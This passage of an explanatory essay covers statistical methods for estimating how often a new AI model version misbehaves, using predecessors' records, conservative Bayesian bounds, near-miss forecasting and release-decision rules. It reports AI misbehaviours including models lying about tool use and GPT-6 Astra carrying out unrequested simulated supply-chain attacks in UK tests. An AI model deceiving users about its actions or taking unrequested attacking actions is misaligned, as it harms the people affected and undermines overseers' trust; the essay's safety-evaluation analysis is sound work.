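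Benchmark scores also help predict one another, because general capability affects all of them. Nobody has demonstrated a similar common factor for misbehaviour. Several kinds of harmful content rose and fell together in the GPT-5 series, but between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, lying about tools tripled while confirmation hacking fell by more than half. A developer could not have reliably inferred one of these changes from the other.

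Suitable prior weights can differ enormously. Suppose a behaviour occurred in 20 of every 100,000 answers from the old version, and releases typically change its rate by a factor of 1.7, the common value estimated earlier from the GPT-5 series. A precise old record then counts as much as about 17,000 new answers, compared with two in the AIMS competition.

The old record shouldn't always dominate. If the developer can simulate 100,000 answers without bias, the prior gets only 15% of the weight. If the simulation is typically off by a factor of 1.5, the prior's share rises to about 42%, close to the equal average that did well for GPT-5.4. Most of that 42% comes from doubts about the simulation's accuracy.

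Using the AIMS weight here, with the prior worth two observations, would produce an absurd estimate. A test of 31 answers would almost certainly contain no cases, so the developer's estimate would fall from 20 in 100,000 to about 1 in 100,000.

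## Rare and severe behaviours

The failures that developers most want to prevent may be far rarer than 20 in 100,000. If a model gives serious help with a weapon in one conversation in 10 million, a test of a few thousand answers will almost certainly include no such case, and the final estimate will depend mostly on the prior.

### What a clean test rules out

If a behaviour has rate p, the chance that n independent answers contain no case is (1 − p)^n. When a test finds no cases, the 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%, or about 3/n. After 1,000 answers without a case, the bound is about 0.3%, which would produce 30,000 cases in 10 million conversations. If the true rate is one in 10 million, a test of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of containing a case. The developer would need about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance.

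Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a test with no failures should change someone's beliefs about the failure rate. If the rate is either p or p/2, a test of n answers with no failures multiplies the odds of the higher rate by [(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]^n. The table uses n = 520, the size of AdvBench, a popular set of harmful requests.

| Higher of the two possible rates | Shift in the odds from 520 clean answers | Clean answers needed for a tenfold shift |
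|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 13.7 times | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.3 times | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.03 times | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.003 times | 460,514 |

An ordinary benchmark can give good evidence about common failures but almost none about rare ones. A single bad answer also gives limited evidence about how often a model fails. If the true rate is either one in 10,000 or one in 20,000, one bad answer roughly doubles the odds that it is the higher one. But a bad answer does prove that the model can fail in this way, and no number of clean answers can disprove that.

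Kaur points out that one more discriminating test can provide as much evidence as thousands of prompts. In an invented example, a team of attackers would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign would then shift the odds ninefold towards the model being safe, as much as about 4,400 clean prompts would if the higher misbehaviour rate is one in 1,000. If the team would also succeed against 85% of safe models, the shift would be only 1.5 times. To measure the team's success rate against unsafe models, a developer has to run the campaign against a model that has the fault, which could be an earlier version that misbehaved.

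### Two priors after the same clean test

Suppose A's logs contain the severe failure in 10 of 100 million conversations. One evaluator sees nothing in B's training that would change the failure rate and keeps A's rate of one in 10 million. A second expects the same rate from most releases but thinks one in 20 introduces a fault that raises it to one in 10,000. A third ignores A's record and uses the Jeffreys prior. The table shows how many cases each expects in 10 million conversations with B.

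| Prior | Before testing | After 1,000 clean answers | After 10,000 | After 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's rate still applies | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5% chance of a fault | 51 | 46 | 20 | 1 |
| Jeffreys | 5 million | 5,000 | 500 | 50 |

The first two priors are both defensible, and A's logs can't be used to choose between them because they contain no information about what happens when A is replaced. After 1,000 clean answers, the two estimates still differ by a factor of 46. A test of 100,000 answers would bring the estimates close together, but only because the feared fault is fairly common. If it occurred once in a million conversations, the developer would need several million clean answers. Ignoring the record, as the third prior does, isn't neutral, because the initial estimate is then that half of all conversations will fail.

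### Replacing a system with one thought to be better

Engineers who assess safety-critical software have studied this problem for decades. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered computers for tasks where failure can be extremely costly. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, asked how far an old system's record can support its replacement, for example when a nuclear plant installs a new emergency shutdown system. They assume that:

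- both systems have the same requirements and work in the same environment
- tests of the new system are independent and representative of real use
- the assessor is confident, with probability 1 − α, that the old system's failure rate is at most p_A
- the assessor has confidence c that the new system's failure rate is no higher than the old one's.

Many priors fit these statements. The method, conservative Bayesian inference, finds the one that gives the new system the highest expected failure rate after n clean tests. Let w = c − α, the smallest probability that the statements allow for the new system's rate being at most p_A. If w is positive, the worst prior puts probability w on exactly p_A and the rest on one higher rate, z. The bound is

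**[w·p_A·(1 − p_A)^n + (1 − w)·z·(1 − z)^n] / [w·(1 − p_A)^n + (1 − w)·(1 − z)^n]**

with z chosen to make the result as large as possible. If z were very high, the tests would probably have revealed it, and if it were close to p_A it would do little harm, so the worst value lies in between. The next table gives the bound for an assessor who is 99% confident that the old system fails on at most 0.1% of demands.

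| Confidence that the new system is no worse | No tests | 10 clean tests | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 11.1% | 0.51% | 0.104% | 0.100% |
| 99% | 2.1% | 0.17% | 0.101% | 0.100% |
| 100% | 1.1% | 0.14% | 0.100% | 0.100% |

The old record helps a lot at first, since someone with a uniform prior and no record would need about 190 clean tests to reach the 0.51% in the first row. But the bound never falls below 0.1%, because the statements are always consistent with the old system being exactly that bad and the new one being no better. This limit disappears if the assessor gives some probability to both systems being perfect. That may be reasonable for a simple shutdown system, but hardly for a language model that chooses its words partly at random.

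For AI, the floor matters less than doubt about whether B is at least as safe as A. Suppose A had no severe failures in 100 million conversations, which makes the developer 99% confident that its failure rate is below about 5 in 100 million. If the developer is 95% confident that B is no worse, the bound on B's rate after 1,000 answers without a severe failure is about one in 43,000. That is roughly 500 times A's bound, but still far lower than the uniform prior's estimate of one in 1,000. If the developer is only one-third confident that B is no worse, the bound rises to about one in 2,100, and most of the benefit of A's record is lost.

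Few developers could justify 95%, because six of nine kinds of harmful content became more common between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 in the data from Williams and colleagues. A developer could more easily defend the claim that B is at most three times as bad as A, since eight of the nine rates either fell or rose by less than a factor of three. The same formula then works with 3p_A in place of p_A. Tripling a very low floor makes little difference, so the looser claim is usually worth using.

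Littlewood and colleagues also found that a prior can be too optimistic even when it looks cautious. Suppose the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse than the old one and uses the old system's whole distribution as the prior for the new one. If that distribution is a Beta with a mean of about 0.1%, the expected failure rate after 100,000 clean tests is 0.9 in 100,000, whereas the conservative answer is 2.6 in 100,000. The ordinary prior gives some probability to very high failure rates, which the tests quickly rule out. But the new system may be somewhat better than a bad old one, good enough to pass the tests but still too unreliable to use.

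### When a longer record stops helping

Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, apply the method to a self-driving car that has driven in one city and will drive in another. The mathematics is the same for a change of version. The company wants 95% confidence that fatal events occur less than once in 100 million miles, about the rate for human drivers. Before testing, it is 90% confident that the car meets a goal 100 times stricter in each city.

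The company needs 75.5 million miles without a fatality if it uses B's record alone. The table, calculated from the paper's formulas, shows how many miles it needs in B if it also uses A's clean record.

| Clean miles in A | 80% confident that B is no worse | 95% confident | 99% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very few | 87 million | 81 million | 77 million |
| 75.5 million | 88 million | 51 million | 12 million |
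| 460 million | 92 million | 17 million | none |
| 10 billion | 188 million | 112 million | none |
| 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 1.0 billion | 0.9 billion |

At 80% confidence in improvement, A's record doesn't help at all. The company's 20% doubt about improvement is larger than its 10% doubt that the car meets the goal in B, so every case in which B is unsafe could be one in which A is safe, and A's clean record can't rule out such cases. At 95%, the record can cut the testing by more than three-quarters, and at 99%, B needs no testing. However, hardly anyone could measure their own confidence precisely enough to tell 95% from 99%.

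The increase at the bottom of the table looks absurd. It happens because the company has not ruled out the possibility that B is dangerous precisely when A is nearly perfect, and a very long clean record makes a nearly perfect A more likely. Most people would reject that possibility, but they would have to build that judgement into the prior and justify it. A long record therefore can't compensate for a weak argument that the new system resembles the old one.

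Both papers assume independent tests. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) derives conservative bounds without that assumption. Those bounds would suit benchmarks that contain many variations of the same prompt.

### Sets of priors

Evaluators can also report the whole range of estimates instead of only the worst. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gets such a range by starting from a set of priors and updating each one. Its model groups tasks into domains, such as coding, and subdomains, such as coding in Python, and weights them by how often people use them. It predicts the chance that a system will complete a given number of future tasks without failing.

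The range of estimates for rare failures can be wide. Suppose the developer considers Beta priors with means m from one in 10 million to one in 100,000, each worth k = 1 million observations. After n clean answers, the estimated failure rate is k·m/(k + n), so the highest estimate stays 100 times the lowest until a failure appears. After 1,000 clean answers, the chance of no failure in the next million conversations ranges from 0.1% to 93%, depending on the prior. After a million clean answers, it ranges from 1.7% to 96%.

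Such a range is still useful because it shows the developer that the test was inconclusive. With a single prior, the developer would have seen a precise figure somewhere in the range and missed this. The method assumes that each task starts in a new session with no memory of earlier ones, so it does not cover agents that work through long sequences of dependent steps.

### Forecasts from near misses

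A test that finds no failures is more informative if the evaluator can tell how close each answer came to failure. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate this from each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model shows the behaviour in response. They get the probability by sampling many answers or by calculating how likely the model is to give a particular harmful answer.

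The researchers found that the highest elicitation probabilities increase predictably as the number of queries grows. If Q(n) is the probability that only one query in n exceeds, then for large n approximately

**−log Q(n) = C · n^(−s)**

where C and s are constants fitted to the ten highest probabilities in the test. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the riskiest in 1,000 has one in 10,000. The power of ten has gone from −6 to −4, or two-thirds of its former size. If it shrinks by the same factor with each further tenfold increase, the riskiest query in 10,000 will have a probability of about 0.2%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1.7%. The developer can therefore expect a serious failure before the test has produced one.

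Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models, using generated requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very wrong. The forecasts were too low only 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

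The largest extrapolations covered a thousandfold increase in queries. The researchers assumed that the test queries came from the same distribution as queries in deployment, but real attackers change their approach when a new model comes out. The forecasts also depend heavily on ten data points and have no error bars.

Estimating the elicitation probabilities can itself take many samples. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, need fewer because they sample from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often. They weight each harmful answer by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered one, then average over all the samples. This can measure a probability of about one in 10,000 with 500 samples. They also report that harmless-looking rewordings of a query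 can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording does not reliably apply to others.

Their test of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, shows why such methods are needed. The model gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each once, always choosing the most probable next word. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

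These methods could make comparisons between versions far more sensitive. Versions A and B might both give 1,000 clean answers, while B's riskiest queries have ten times the elicitation probability of A's. The developer would then know, before B fails, that A's record is a poor guide to B's behaviour. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) uses the forecasts differently, fine-tuning a model so that its worst case is easier to predict from a small set of tasks.

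### Beliefs and decisions

Whether a developer should release B depends on the costs of failure and delay as well as the estimated number of failures. In the earlier example, the first two evaluators saw the same test but expected 1 and 46 severe failures, respectively, in 10 million conversations. If each failure costs $1 million and a delay costs $10 million, the first evaluator should release B and the second should wait.

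Kaur gives the standard expected-cost rule for a choice between release and delay. Release the system if

**P(unsafe) × cost of releasing an unsafe system ≤ P(safe) × cost of delaying a safe one**

If releasing an unsafe system is L times as bad as delaying a safe one, the developer should release a system only when the odds that it is unsafe are at most 1/L.

Suppose L is 50 and A's record makes the developer 99% sure that B is safe. The odds that B is unsafe are 1 to 99, so under the rule the developer should release it. Then a test gives an alarming result that is 20 times as likely from an unsafe system as from a safe one. The probability that B is unsafe rises to 17%, and the developer should now delay the release even though it still believes B is probably safe. It can justify the delay without declaring A's record irrelevant. If the fault were minor and a delay would do more harm,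 the developer should release B despite the same test result.

The rule can also justify waiting after a good result. Suppose one in five comparable releases was unsafe, and B passes a test that shifts the odds tenfold in its favour. The probability that B is unsafe falls from 20% to 2.4%, but the rule's limit is just under 2% when L is 50. The developer should therefore hold B back because of the record, even though it now considers B almost certainly safe.

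A developer also needs more evidence when the potential harm is greater. Starting from even odds with L at 100, Kaur calculates that a developer needs 915 clean answers if an unsafe system fails once in 100 answers and a safe one fails half as often. If the unsafe system fails once in 10,000 answers and the safe one still fails half as often, the developer needs about 92,000.

The weak point of the rule is L. A delay mostly hurts the developer, while a severe failure may mostly hurt other people, so a developer will tend to set L too low. That is a good reason for someone outside the company to set it. Developers can also choose a limited release or more testing, which may be better than either option in the rule.

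### How developers use earlier models' records

Kaur notes that developers commonly compare a new model's safety results with those of earlier versions. As described earlier, OpenAI's 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 reports results from GPT-5.4, which OpenAI used to check the accuracy of the deployment simulation and to compare the two models on the same coding sessions.

There are good reasons to judge a new model against its predecessor. The predecessor may have had hundreds of millions of real conversations, far more than any test can cover, and comparing both models on the same prompts removes errors that affect them equally. Other industries have similar rules. Littlewood and colleagues mention the FDA's 510(k) process, which simplifies approval for medical devices that are substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and a French requirement that railway changes keep safety at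 least as high as before.

According to Salako and colleagues, the industrial standard IEC 61508 accepts past use as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions. They say this is arguably too strict, because experience with a slightly different version is still relevant. Applied to AI, the rule would exclude the records of all earlier versions.

An earlier version's clean record can be especially misleading for severe behaviour. It may never have helped with a cyberattack because it lacked the skill, in which case its record is no evidence about whether a more capable successor would refuse. Comparing each version only with its predecessor can also hide a gradual decline. If each release is allowed to be 20% worse than the last, the model could be about six times as bad as the original after ten releases. Developers should therefore also set a limit that stays the same across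 releases.

Many published records also lack the detail needed to set a prior. Kaur examined nine public documents from AI developers and found only one harm rate with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reports that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, so between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 responses could have been harmful, a rate of 0.2% to 1.2% per response.

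A predecessor's rate can be a badly misleading forecast for a new model. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that, in UK AI Security Institute tests, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra carried out an attack nobody had requested in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A forecast of no change from Sol would have been too low by a factor of 4.6.

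A small test would have been enough to reveal this. Suppose a developer had seen the attack in 7 of 24 Astra runs (29.2%). At GPT-5.6 Sol's rate, a result that high would occur about once in 2,000 such tests. A fixed prior with the weight of 100 observations would still have given an estimate of only 10.7%, so the developer would have needed to check whether the prior and the new results conflicted before averaging them. The behaviour was severe but common enough in the simulation for a few dozen runs to outweigh the predecessor's record. OpenAI's cyber classifiers were off in these runs, so neither model's rate applies to ordinary use, where the behaviour may be so rare that the estimate again depends mainly on the prior.
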